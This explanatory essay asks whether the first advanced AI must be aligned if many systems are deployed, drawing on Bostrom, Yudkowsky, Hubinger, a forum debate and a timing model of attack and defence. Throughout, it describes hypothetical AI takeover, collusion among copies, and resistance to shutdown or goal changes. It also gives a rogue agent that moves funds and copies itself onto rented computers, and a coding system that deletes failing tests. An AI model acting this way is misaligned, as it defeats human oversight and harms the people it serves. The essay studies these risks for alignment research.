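# Does the first advanced AI system need to be aligned if many different systems are deployed?

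## Why the first system was thought to decide the outcome

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that try to do what their users or operators want, within limits that other people can accept. Researchers disagree about how much depends on the first very capable system. Some think it will determine the future, so aligning it is the task that matters. Others expect many companies, governments and individuals to deploy different systems. In that case, a misaligned leading system would not necessarily be fatal, and aligning everyone else's assistants and tools would still be useful.

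Alignment is a matter of degree. When told to make a broken program pass its tests, an aligned coding system repairs the program, while a misaligned one may quietly delete the tests. Most systems fall somewhere between always doing one and always doing the other. Alignment also involves how a system treats people other than its user, so a system that empties a neighbour's bank account because its user told it to is obedient but not aligned. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades, uses "alignment" to mean reliably directing superintelligent AI at the objectives its makers intended. Superintelligent AI is AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science, business and war.

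An AI system counts as advanced once it can do most of the work that decides who holds power, including research, persuasion and cyber operations. For example, a program that could replace a drug company's laboratory staff, run its lobbying and break into its competitors' networks would qualify. The first advanced system is the first to reach that level. The leader is whichever system is most capable at a given time, so a newer system can become the leader.

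Most people will deal with more limited software. A personal assistant handles many tasks for one person or organisation. A shopkeeper's assistant, for example, might answer the mail, reorder stock and argue with a supplier about a late delivery. A tool system, such as a phone app that translates a menu, does a narrow job on request and pursues no goals between requests.

### A lead that nobody could answer

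The older view starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to block any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would end up with a singleton. He thought a technological breakthrough could plausibly lead to one, since an agency with a decisive lead could stop everyone else from catching up.

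A bad singleton would be worse than a bad government because it would have no neighbours that could correct it. Bostrom pointed out that when a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and ideas from better-run places may reach it. People who now place hope in having many different AI systems largely hope that the systems will correct one another as neighbouring states do.

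In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) then worked out how one AI project might get that far ahead. He calls the required lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter for an online reading group, defines this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In plainer terms, it is a decisive lead, large enough for its holder to defeat everyone else before they can respond.

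Whether any project gains a decisive advantage depends largely on how far the front-runner is ahead of the next project and how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In six Cold War technologies that Bostrom examined, the runner-up trailed by anything from about one month, for putting a person in space, to about 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. For the atomic bomb the gap was 49 months. If the takeoff lasts days, the front-runner will almost certainly finish before its nearest competitor has begun, whereas several projects will go through it at the same time if it lasts decades.

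Bostrom worked through a middle case in which the leading project begins its takeoff six months before the next, and each takeoff lasts a year. After nine months, a project reaches what he calls the crossover, when the system's own work begins to supply most of its further improvement. It reaches strong superintelligence three months later. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while its competitor, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover only in month 15. Bostrom thought those three months, when the competitor still depends mostly on outside effort, would be enough for the leader to disable its competitors and make its position permanent.

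If both projects follow the same path, the leader reaches superintelligence before the follower crosses over whenever the time from crossover to superintelligence is shorter than the head start. The nine slow months don't affect this. If the time from crossover to superintelligence were eight months instead of three, the follower would cross over two months before the leader finished. The head start stays at six months throughout, but the difference in ability grows because the leader speeds up first.

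The example assumes that the follower cannot simply copy the leader. Bostrom defended this by arguing that a project committed to a worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch its competitor closely. The example also assumes that three months of superiority is enough to disable everyone else. That depends on weapons, computer networks and politics, so a timetable cannot establish it.

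A lead is useful only if its holder exploits it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to create a world government, by threat or by treaty, though people proposed both. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be readier than a human group to use such an advantage. He also thought it could keep a long-range plan secret more easily, since its parts could be perfectly loyal, with no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. He therefore warned in his preface that "we will only get one chance," because an unfriendly superintelligence, once built, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

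Even then, some people disagreed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, observed that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Others added that weaker parties would band together against a front-runner, an objection that AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases. Christiano's figure is rough and reflects the budgets of its day, but he was right that anyone who expects AI to give one project control of the world has to explain why it would differ from earlier technologies.

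### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave the starkest version of the older view in 2022. He argued that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone operates a system so capable that it would kill everybody if it were misaligned. Given a hundred years and unlimited retries, he would expect people to solve the problem by learning from their failures. But nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, and practice on weaker systems may not help enough, because some faults may appear only in a system that could defeat its makers.

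Yudkowsky's argument depends much less than Bostrom's on a race between projects. He was concerned with the machine's lead over humanity, and he doubted that adding more machines would close it, since he expected superintelligences to bargain with each other and leave people out. He also thought that aligning the first system would not be enough. Other developers would have equally dangerous technology within a couple of years. Each would face a critical try of its own, and a single failure anywhere would be fatal, so the first system would also have to do something drastic to stop them.

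MIRI still took this position in 2025, and its essay explains why early mistakes might be so hard to undo. A system that pursues a goal persistently and skilfully has a reason to resist being given a different one, because the old goal would then probably go unachieved. It has the same reason to resist being shut down, or to get around any other obstacle. Developers make today's chatbots presentable by correcting them repeatedly, which works only if the system cannot or does not resist. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene aggressively. They give no calculation for this figure, which is a judgement that depends on how capable and single-minded one expects these systems to be.

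### Winning by power, or by inheritance

Discussions of the subject often conflate two different ways the first system could decide the outcome. One is through power. In this scenario, which Bostrom describes, the system or whoever controls it gains a decisive lead and uses it. The outcome then depends on how far ahead the leader is, how fast systems improve, and how well others can defend themselves. A close competitor with a sound system would reduce the danger.

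The other is inheritance, in which developers pass on one system's alignment or misalignment to the systems they build from it, with it or in imitation of it. A company may adapt the first system for a hundred customers. Its engineers may use that system to write training material for the next one. A competitor may copy the recipe because it appears to work. If the original had a hidden flaw, the flaw could spread in each of these ways, as a bad airbag design can end up in cars from a dozen manufacturers. The first system would then have shaped the outcome without defeating anyone, and a close competitor would not protect against the flaw if it had the same one.

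So evidence against one of these explanations may not weaken the other. If several developers were about equally advanced, a takeover by the front-runner would be less likely, but their systems could still share a defect. Finding that the systems have unrelated faults would count against inheritance, but a sufficiently powerful front-runner could still take over.

### How many hold power, and how alike their systems are

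The two stories involve two separate facts about the world, its polarity and its homogeneity. Polarity is how many actors or systems hold power. A world is unipolar if one holds overwhelming power and multipolar if several hold comparable power. Homogeneity is how similar the deployed systems are, and the term is vague unless we specify in what respect. For example, two assistants may run on the same algorithm but have learned from very different data, and either fact could affect how they behave. The most important similarity here is in alignment, meaning whether the systems tend to be all trustworthy or all untrustworthy.

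People easily assume that one power means one kind of system and that many powers mean many kinds. All four combinations are possible.

| | Homogeneous: the systems are alike in alignment | Heterogeneous: the systems differ in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Unipolar: one actor holds overwhelming power** | A laboratory gains a decisive lead and runs a million copies of one model | A dominant government runs a military planner, a research system and a tax inspector from different builders, each with different faults |
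| **Multipolar: several actors hold comparable power** | Rival banks, ministries and armies all run lightly adapted near-copies of one company's model | Several states and companies train systems by their own methods, and some turn out more trustworthy than others |

Bostrom allowed for something like the government in the upper right. He wrote that a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain an enormous variety of agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. One organisation with many different systems could in principle use some of them to check the others. A flaw in the first system would then do less harm than in a laboratory full of copies of one system, even though power would be just as concentrated.

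In the lower-left case, competition may offer little protection because the competing systems are near-copies of one original model. If the original misbehaves under some rare condition, all the copies may too, even though a regulator counting companies would see a safe variety. High training costs and the habit of copying whatever works both make this case more likely. The first system matters a great deal here too, solely because later systems inherit its traits.

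The outcome in that world depends on whether the copies act together. Grace noted that the instances of a single AI might together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different parties control them and they do not form a strategic unit. If the copies began acting together against their owners, which researchers call collusion, they would become a single power even though they were spread across many organisations.

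The case for worrying less about the first system is strongest in the lower right, where no one can simply impose a result and no single flaw is shared by all the systems. That situation is not obviously stable, because one of the states or companies might pull ahead later, or the others might abandon their own methods and buy the market leader's.

### Three things "needs" can mean

"Does the first advanced system need to be aligned?" sounds like one question, and people who answer it differently are sometimes answering different ones.

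The question may be about survival, that is, whether people will die out or permanently lose control of their future if the first system is misaligned. Yudkowsky's argument concerns this sense of the question, and he counted almost any outcome with survivors as a success.

The question may instead be whether an aligned first system is needed for a future most people would want, rather than just for survival. People could survive a misaligned first system and still end up much poorer, less free, or controlled by whoever owned the best machines.

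The last sense concerns where effort should go. A foundation with money for ten more researchers has to decide whether they should work on the most capable system or on the assistants and tools that everybody else will use. It cannot decide this from the stakes alone. Even if aligning the most capable system is vital, that work might already have enough people, or be too hard for ten more to make a difference. The same ten might quickly solve a neglected problem with ordinary assistants.

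The question applies when many actors deploy advanced systems, the systems differ in how well they are aligned, and nobody yet has a decisive lead. If the first of these systems is misaligned, can people still survive, can they still reach a good outcome, and where would an additional hour of alignment work help most?

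## The argument that other systems still matter, premise by premise

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first advanced system's alignment would be "absolutely critical" even if progress is slow and nobody gains a decisive lead. This was because he expected many organisations to end up running systems that are much the same underneath, and above all equally trustworthy or untrustworthy.

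Hubinger's reasons were mostly about cost. Training an advanced system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license a copy than to train a competitor. A government that refuses to depend on a foreign system may pay for its own, but a failed training run would be so expensive that the government would probably use the method that had already worked. Developers will then adapt the first system, or use it to help build the next one, and its alignment will carry over. Smaller and more reckless groups will eventually be able to afford an equivalent of the first system, but he thought the best systems would by then be so far ahead that theirs would pose little danger.

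If he was right, people will never lead a coalition of trustworthy machines against untrustworthy ones, because the two kinds will hardly ever exist at the same time. People may not get a warning either, since many deceptive near-copies could wait for the best moment and act together. One commenter compared this to a mutiny on a ship. The captain is unlikely to see a small, failed mutiny first, because the sailors planning one will keep quiet until there are enough of them to win.

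Another commenter agreed with Hubinger that the systems would probably be alike in alignment, but expected this because people would work to make them safe. The commenter thought similar algorithms would not be enough, since companies fine-tune a general model by training it further on examples from their own line of work. Two identical models may end up behaving differently if an insurer fine-tunes one to sell policies and a tax office fine-tunes the other to check returns. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only directs it to a task it could already do. In his view, the system is either really trying to do what people ask or has some other goal, and he didn't expect a little extra training to change which. Experiments can test this claim.

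The same commenter pointed out that people can learn from faults in deployed systems and correct them, which should make later systems better aligned than earlier ones. Hubinger was less hopeful because he thought many organisations would keep copying a method even after its safety problems had appeared.

### A chatbot against a money-making agent

A commenter who sided with Hubinger argued that competitors tend to settle on the same design, and gave fighter planes as an example. Nearly all the fighters of the First World War were cloth-covered biplanes, while the Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero of the Second World War were all metal monoplanes with much in common. Someone replied that this depends on what one counts, since vehicles in general are extremely varied. If AI develops as a collection of specialised services, there may be as many kinds of AI system as kinds of vehicle.

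The first commenter replied to this too, arguing that any group competing for control of the future would need persuasion, science, engineering and other skills. Each would therefore assemble a similar set of specialists, just as the Japanese, American and Soviet armed forces all had fighters, trucks and battleships. But the commenter added that this works only if each group can make its specialists loyal, because a group that can't align a certain kind of system can't safely add one to its side.

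The reply then described how that could lead to a conflict between different kinds of systems. Suppose researchers learn to align models trained by supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce examples, but not those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it a reward. People build both anyway, because a language model trained by supervised learning makes a better chatbot, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning seems better at making profitable decisions for a company. The agent then goes rogue, and people with a helpful language model face an agent built to make money.

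Neither side can easily copy the other's strengths. The people would like their own agent that is skilled at making money, but they don't know how to build one that stays loyal. The agent might not know how to build a language model that stays loyal to it, either. A language model could develop a goal of its own, but that goal might be nothing like the agent's, and the two could fight each other.

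The variety would also give people more chances to notice that something is wrong. If developers use a dozen training methods, a system from any one of them may misbehave early and openly, which would give people reason to suspect the others. Systems built so differently might also be bad at understanding each other and so have trouble planning a joint revolt. According to the reply, the first advanced system's alignment is "not as important" in such a world, but even if everyone is training unaligned chatbots, "you still care about aligning everyone's personal assistants."

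The scenario is partly out of date, because developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, so a safe chatbot and a dangerous agent may be the same program doing two jobs. But the argument doesn't depend on the division between chatbots and agents. It requires only that people know how to align some useful kinds of system and not others, and that the two kinds don't go wrong together.

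### Five premises

The reply is only a few lines long and leaves most of its assumptions unstated. For a misaligned leader to be survivable in the way it suggests, five things have to be true:

1. No system wins before others can respond.
2. The first system's misalignment does not spread to the rest.
3. Developers can make assistants and tools that serve their users.
4. Together, people and these systems can hold off the leader.
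5. Misaligned systems do not combine with the aligned ones' opponents, and do not corrupt the aligned ones.

Suppose the money-making agent belongs to a trading firm. On Monday it begins moving the firm's funds to accounts that nobody else controls and renting computers on which to run copies of itself. On Thursday a bank's fraud assistant raises the alarm. The alarm helps only if the agent hasn't yet done something irreversible. In Bostrom's worked example, the leader needed no more than three months of superiority to disable its competitors, so even an alert bank might be too late. Even if the bank and the police stop this agent, a more capable one may appear the following year, and people will need time to respond to that one too.

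The bank's assistant must also be free of the agent's flaw. In the scenario it probably is, because different people trained the two systems by different methods. It might share the flaw if the bank's supplier had saved money by having the agent write the assistant's training examples. The defence can still work if some systems share the flaw, as long as enough are sound in the places that matter, such as banks, power companies and the firms that rent out computers.

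An assistant without the agent's flaw can still be no help. It might flatter the bank's managers, hide its own mistakes, or follow instructions that a criminal has planted in an email. The reply assumed that researchers would know how to align language models, which is a difficult technical problem.

Tools seem like an easier case, but a rogue agent could still use them. A commenter doubted that alignment applies to a program like AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the person who replied was willing to count such tools as aligned for the sake of argument. But a program with no goals of its own will work for whoever runs it, so a rogue agent that rents AlphaFold 2 will get the same predictions as a hospital would.

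Perhaps the defenders don't need any system they can fully trust. The Cold Takes blog post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* raises the possibility of "checks and balances", in which people use some AI systems to criticise, supervise and even rewrite others. For example, a bank might have three AI assistants from different suppliers inspect each large transfer, and block it if any of them objects. The bank would then depend less on each assistant and more on the group, because the arrangement fails if all three share a blind spot or agree to keep quiet.

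The argument also requires the defenders to be strong enough. The trading agent may be better at breaking into computers than any one assistant is at guarding them, although there will be many more assistants. The researcher Eric Drexler has described a future where people use a wide range of AI services instead of one all-purpose agent. A common objection is that these services will be slower if people insist on making the important decisions. A fraud assistant that must wait for a manager's signature is easier to trust, but the trading agent doesn't need permission and can act faster. The computer scientist Boaz Barak nevertheless argues that people can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

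The last premise is that the agent will find no allies among the other systems. The commenter who proposed the scenario thought that failed training probably leaves a system with a more or less random goal, so two misaligned systems would be unlikely to share one. Hubinger disagreed. He thought that a given training method favours certain simple substitutes for what people intended, and that separate training runs would tend to arrive at similar ones. If he is right, systems that went wrong in the same way are the most likely to share a goal.

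They may not need a shared goal anyway. Another commenter pointed out that many soldiers in the Second World War didn't believe in the cause and would happily have deserted, yet their armies still fought. An agent seeking money could likewise pay one seeking computing power. It may also find it fairly easy to build allies that help it make money, since money is easy to measure. And it could turn the defenders' systems against them, for example by breaking into the bank's assistant or bribing the clerk who supervises it.

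Variety among the systems makes some of these conditions easier to meet and others harder. If assistants come from many different builders, a flaw is less likely to spread among them, and the misaligned ones may find it harder to cooperate, but so may the aligned ones. A bank's assistant and a power company's assistant might describe the same attack in incompatible ways, and neither might have reason to trust the other's warning. The aligned assistants do have an advantage because their owners can sign contracts, agree on common standards and call the police. The argument therefore works best if the assistants have different faults but can still share information reliably.

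### Worth something, or enough

People draw two different conclusions from arguments like this one. The weak conclusion is that aligning assistants and tools has some value even if the first advanced system turns out to be misaligned. The strong conclusion is that the first system need not be aligned, because the others will be enough. The reply's claim that the first system's alignment is less important falls between the two.

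| Premise | For aligning assistants to be worth something | For a misaligned first system to be survivable through this defence |
|---|---|---|
| No system wins before others can respond | A fair chance of some delay is enough | Must hold for the first system and for every later leader |
| The first system's misalignment does not spread | Not needed if developers can remove the flaw from the assistants | Must hold for enough systems to mount a defence |
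| Developers can make assistants and tools that serve their users | Must hold for some useful systems | Must hold widely, including when the leader is attacking them |
| People and these systems can hold off the leader | Not needed | Must hold |
| Misaligned systems do not combine or corrupt the others | Not needed | Must hold well enough that the defence still works |

The weak conclusion is hard to deny. An assistant that protects a pensioner's savings for five years has done some good, even if a misaligned leader takes over in the sixth. The case for this conclusion fails mainly if assistants can't be made trustworthy at all, or if the leader wins too quickly for anyone to use them. Inherited flaws can even strengthen the case. If assistants pick up a flaw from the first system by default, and a month of careful work would remove it, that month does more good than it would have if the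 assistants had been sound from the start.

But the weak conclusion is also modest. Work on assistants can be worth something and still do less good than work on the leader.

The strong conclusion needs much more, because all five premises must hold. Suppose each premise is 90 percent likely to hold, given that the ones before it do. The chance that all five hold is then about 59 percent (0.9^5). At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. So someone who finds every premise plausible may still have no good reason to rely on the whole argument.

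These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the chance that people survive. People might survive a misaligned leading system for other reasons, such as its goals being modest or its operators noticing the problem and switching it off. Each probability also has to take the earlier premises as given, because the premises tend to be true or false together. For instance, evidence that the systems have unrelated flaws should raise confidence both that the first system's misalignment hasn't spread and that the misaligned systems won't easily join forces. Multiplying five separate guesses could therefore make the argument look weaker than it is.

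Even if all five premises hold, they show little more than that people would survive. The assistants might keep the trading agent from seizing control, but it could still end up owning half the economy. To show that people would reach a future most of them want, the argument would also have to show that the defenders could keep a reasonable share of wealth and influence.

### One survivor or a large population

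The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to offer a simpler reason to prefer a world with many systems. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems that plan strategically and seek power, and they assume that any that survive will eventually become superintelligent. In the thought experiment, each new AGI has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned with humanity. They ask whether people would be safer if one AGI defeated all the others or if a large population of AGIs went on cooperating and competing.

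If only one system survives, there is roughly a 10 percent chance that it is aligned, whereas in a large population the aligned share will be close to a tenth, by the law of large numbers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the large population is probably safer, because people would have at least some powerful advocates. They suggest that people could survive if the aligned systems formed a "critical mass". Even without one, they suggest, people might retain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

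If each system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, independent of the others, then between 4 and 16 out of 100 systems will be aligned about 97 percent of the time. The chance that none is aligned is 0.9^100, which is less than 1 in 30,000.

Hubinger doubted that the systems' chances of being aligned would be independent. If all 100 systems are copies of one original, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them is aligned, so the population is no safer than a single system. If they are instead 20 copies each of five independent designs, the chance that all of them are misaligned falls to 59 percent. Adding more copies doesn't protect people because it doesn't add separate chances to get alignment right.

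Independence isn't sufficient either. If each system has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, a large independent population will predictably be about a tenth aligned, which helps only if a tenth is enough. Suppose people survive whenever at least 5 percent of the systems are aligned. Then 100 independent systems give them about a 98 percent chance. If they need 30 percent, their chance is practically zero, and they would be better off with a single surviving system that has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned.

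If a tenth of the systems are aligned, they might not hold a tenth of the power. A misaligned system could copy itself onto most of the world's computers, and the aligned systems would then be a tenth of the designs but a tiny part of the population. The coalition idea also depends on power. A small state can usually offer its partners something, such as a port or a vote, but it isn't clear what people could offer a group of superintelligences. On the other hand, if misaligned systems are more willing to strike first, a single surviving system is less likely to be aligned than one picked at random, so its chance of being aligned may be below 10 percent.

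War between the systems could also harm people, even if many of the systems were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long and fruitless conflict. They accept that if lasting war were likely enough, people might do better to gamble on a single AGI. On balance, though, they tentatively prefer many.

Having many systems is most valuable when each one is unlikely to be aligned. Suppose one system in ten is aligned, there is a 50 percent chance that this would be enough to protect people in peacetime, and a lasting war would kill everyone. A single surviving system would have a 10 percent chance of being aligned, so the population is safer unless the chance of a lasting war is above 80 percent. If researchers get better at alignment, so that six systems in ten are aligned and there is a 90 percent chance that this would be enough in peacetime,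 the single survivor would have a 60 percent chance of being aligned. The population is then worse if the chance of a lasting war is above one in three.

The thought experiment also begins after the most dangerous period, since a large population of systems can exist only if none has already eliminated the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein devote most of their paper to whether the first AGI can attack before a later one has prepared its defence.

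## Whether the leader could win before others respond

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat this as a race between a leader preparing an attack and a follower preparing a defence. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers another actor that hasn't yet put up a defence, such as a break-in that wipes a competitor's computers. They also define "takeoff" a little differently from Bostrom, as the period from when an AGI is created to when it acts autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. This period may end well before the AGI becomes superintelligent.

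Their model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (T) is how long each AGI's takeoff lasts.
- Lag time (L) is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (A) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (D) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

Count the days from the start of the leader's takeoff. The leader can attack on day T + A at the earliest. The follower starts L days later, goes through its own takeoff and then prepares, so its defence is ready on day L + T + D. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

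T + A < L + T + D

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving:

A < L + D

So in this model the length of takeoff doesn't matter in itself. Even a ten-year takeoff won't protect a follower that starts a year late if an attack takes only a month. A slow takeoff may still help indirectly by shortening the lag, for example if it gives other developers time to catch up.

The cancellation works only if both takeoffs last equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that the extra constraints on aligned systems make them somewhat less capable. If an aligned follower needs 30 more days to get through takeoff, the effect is the same as 30 more days of lag.

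Another way to write the condition is L > A − D. The leader's head start must be longer than the time an attack takes minus the time a defence takes. If an attack takes ten days and a defence takes four, the head start must be longer than six days. If attacking is quicker than defending, the leader wins without any head start.

### Two worked cases

Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. They don't specify a unit, but the numbers make sense as days.

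| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Average of L + D − A | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | 57 | About 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | −12 | About 0.003 |

The leader wins whenever L + D − A is above zero. If the three times vary independently, the standard deviation of that total is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. With the long lag, this is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days. The average total of 57 days is 17 standard deviations above zero, so the leader is practically certain to win. With the short lag, the standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days, and the average is 2.75 standard deviations below zero. If the total is normally distributed, the leader then wins only about 0.3 percent of the time.

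The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes we can predict the attack time to within a few days. If the averages stay the same but the standard deviation is 10 days for the lag and 15 for the attack, the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.3 percent to about 25 percent.

Someone who can't put numbers on the times can still rank them by length. The leader is bound to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. This person might give a 92 percent probability to the rankings in which the leader is bound to win. The leader's overall chance of winning could be higher, since the lag and defence time might still add up to more than the attack time in the remaining cases.

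The 92 percent is an example, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that both conditions are fairly likely to hold. So although they would prefer a world with many systems, they think the first AGI may have a good chance of preventing it.

### Whether the leader would attack

The simple model assumes that there are only two AGIs, that both know which is ahead, and that the leader attacks and the follower defends as soon as they can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax these assumptions.

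First they let the leader decide whether an attack is worth the risk. If p is its chance of success, it attacks when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

Suppose the leader values winning at 100, leaving the follower alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 percent. If retaliation or lost trade lowered the value of a failed attack to −100, the leader would attack only if it thought its chance was above 80 percent. So a follower that can't stop an attack may still deter one, as long as the leader isn't sure of winning.

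Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. An AGI might know that it and its competitor are six months apart but think it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. If it is behind, its attack is less likely to work, and the competitor may strike while the AGI is still preparing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the AGI would then have more reason to defend itself.

Adding more AGIs makes it harder for the leader to win outright, because it has to beat all of them before they are ready to defend themselves. The nearest competitor matters most, since an AGI that is two years behind will rarely be ready in time. If the systems have different weaknesses, the attack also takes longer, because the leader needs a separate plan for each. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that this variety could make the systems harder to align, because a method that works on one may not work on another.

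The model leaves out bargaining, although two sides can usually find a deal that both would prefer to a fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a deal would hold here, because each AGI would have reason to misrepresent its strength and the leader could accept a concession and attack anyway. They acknowledge that the leader might keep the deal if it had enough to gain from trade.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that a finished defence always works and an unfinished one never does. Real defences often work partially, and a much more capable leader might break through one that would stop an equal. They posted the paper as a draft for comments, and no journal version seems to have followed, so the model is best used to see which quantities matter.

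### How far apart the developers are

Only the lag can be estimated from present data, and only roughly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, by contrast, 17 models held the top score in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

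That figure counts models, so some of the changes of leader happened within one company. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days before OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. A competing company may therefore need more than seven weeks to catch up.

A competing developer sometimes needs about seven weeks to nearly match a rival's score. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and Epoch gave it a score of 161.3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 47 days later, and it scored 161.0.

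Other groups are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026) reported in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had put the gap at three months in October 2025. Epoch also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

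The table below illustrates the model with these lags. It assumes that each lag has a standard deviation (SD) of 20 days, that a defence takes 30 days on average (SD 10), and that an attack takes an average of either 60 days (SD 20) or 180 days (SD 60).

| Source of the lag | Average lag | Leader's chance if an attack takes about 60 days | Leader's chance if an attack takes about 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
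| Median time at the top of the index | 49 days | 74% | 6% |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 120 days | Over 99% | 32% |
| Chinese models behind American ones | 210 days | Over 99% | 83% |

Only the average lags are based on any evidence. The other numbers are placeholders, and today's lags may not last until someone builds the first advanced system. But the table shows that a seven-week lag isn't necessarily safe. If an attack takes two months, the leader will probably win even against its closest competitor. If it takes six months, the closest competitor will probably be ready in time, but someone relying on an open-weight model has much less time to spare.

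### What a public score misses

Epoch AI measures each model's lead from its release date, but developers can use a model before they release it. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Selected partners were using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. If the leading company keeps its models private for four months and its closest competitor does so for one, the real lag is three months longer than the release dates suggest. If both wait four months, the release dates give the right lag.

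The index also doesn't measure how many copies of a system a company can run. A company that can run a million copies has an advantage over one that can run ten thousand, even if their systems have the same score. Matching an earlier system's score doesn't always take as much computing power, though. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro about eight and a half months after GPT-5 and got almost the same score. Epoch AI estimates that training V4 Pro took about a seventh of the computation used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. A follower may be able to reach last year's level with less computation and still be unable to run as many copies as the leader.

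The scores are not precise enough to measure a lead of a few weeks. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in one edition of Epoch's table and 161.3 in another. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about seven weeks of progress, as long as the median model stays at the top. The conversion from points to months is also uncertain. Edwards and Emberson found that open-weight models were eight points behind on average. That would be nearly seven months of progress at the same rate, but they put the lag at four months.

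Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, so the index may overstate what some of them can do. If followers do this more than leaders, the real gap is wider than it looks. An average over many tests may also hide a large lead in the one skill an attack requires. A company could match its competitors in mathematics and science but be six months ahead in hacking.

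### Whether AI research would widen a lead

A gradual takeoff can still produce a decisive lead, according to the AI Impacts essay on soft takeoff. One reason to take this seriously is that the same head start in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Epoch found that the best models that don't reason at length before answering improved by about 6 points a year, compared with 14 for those that do. A seven-week lead amounts to 0.8 points at the slower rate and 1.9 at the faster one. At ten times the faster rate, it would be about 19 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out almost two and a half years apart.

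Bostrom thought a widening gap in ability would help the leader win. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model, the gap has no effect of its own because only the three times matter. They leave open which view models a conflict better. Bostrom's seems more realistic if a leader can use greater ability to overcome a finished defence or to attack sooner.

Faster systems could favour the leader even if the gap in ability stayed the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower lags by 51 days, so the leader wins by one day. If both AGIs had fewer resources, so that attacking and defending each took 50 percent longer, the attack would take 150 days. The follower would be ready after 126 days, including its lag, and would survive. If better AI instead made attack and defence ten times faster, an attack would take 10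 days and a defence 5, so a lag of six days would be enough for the leader to win.

Developers could speed up progress by having AI systems do AI research. Better software would then do more research and produce still better software, a process called a software feedback loop. Whether this loop widens a lead depends on whether each improvement arrives sooner than the one before.

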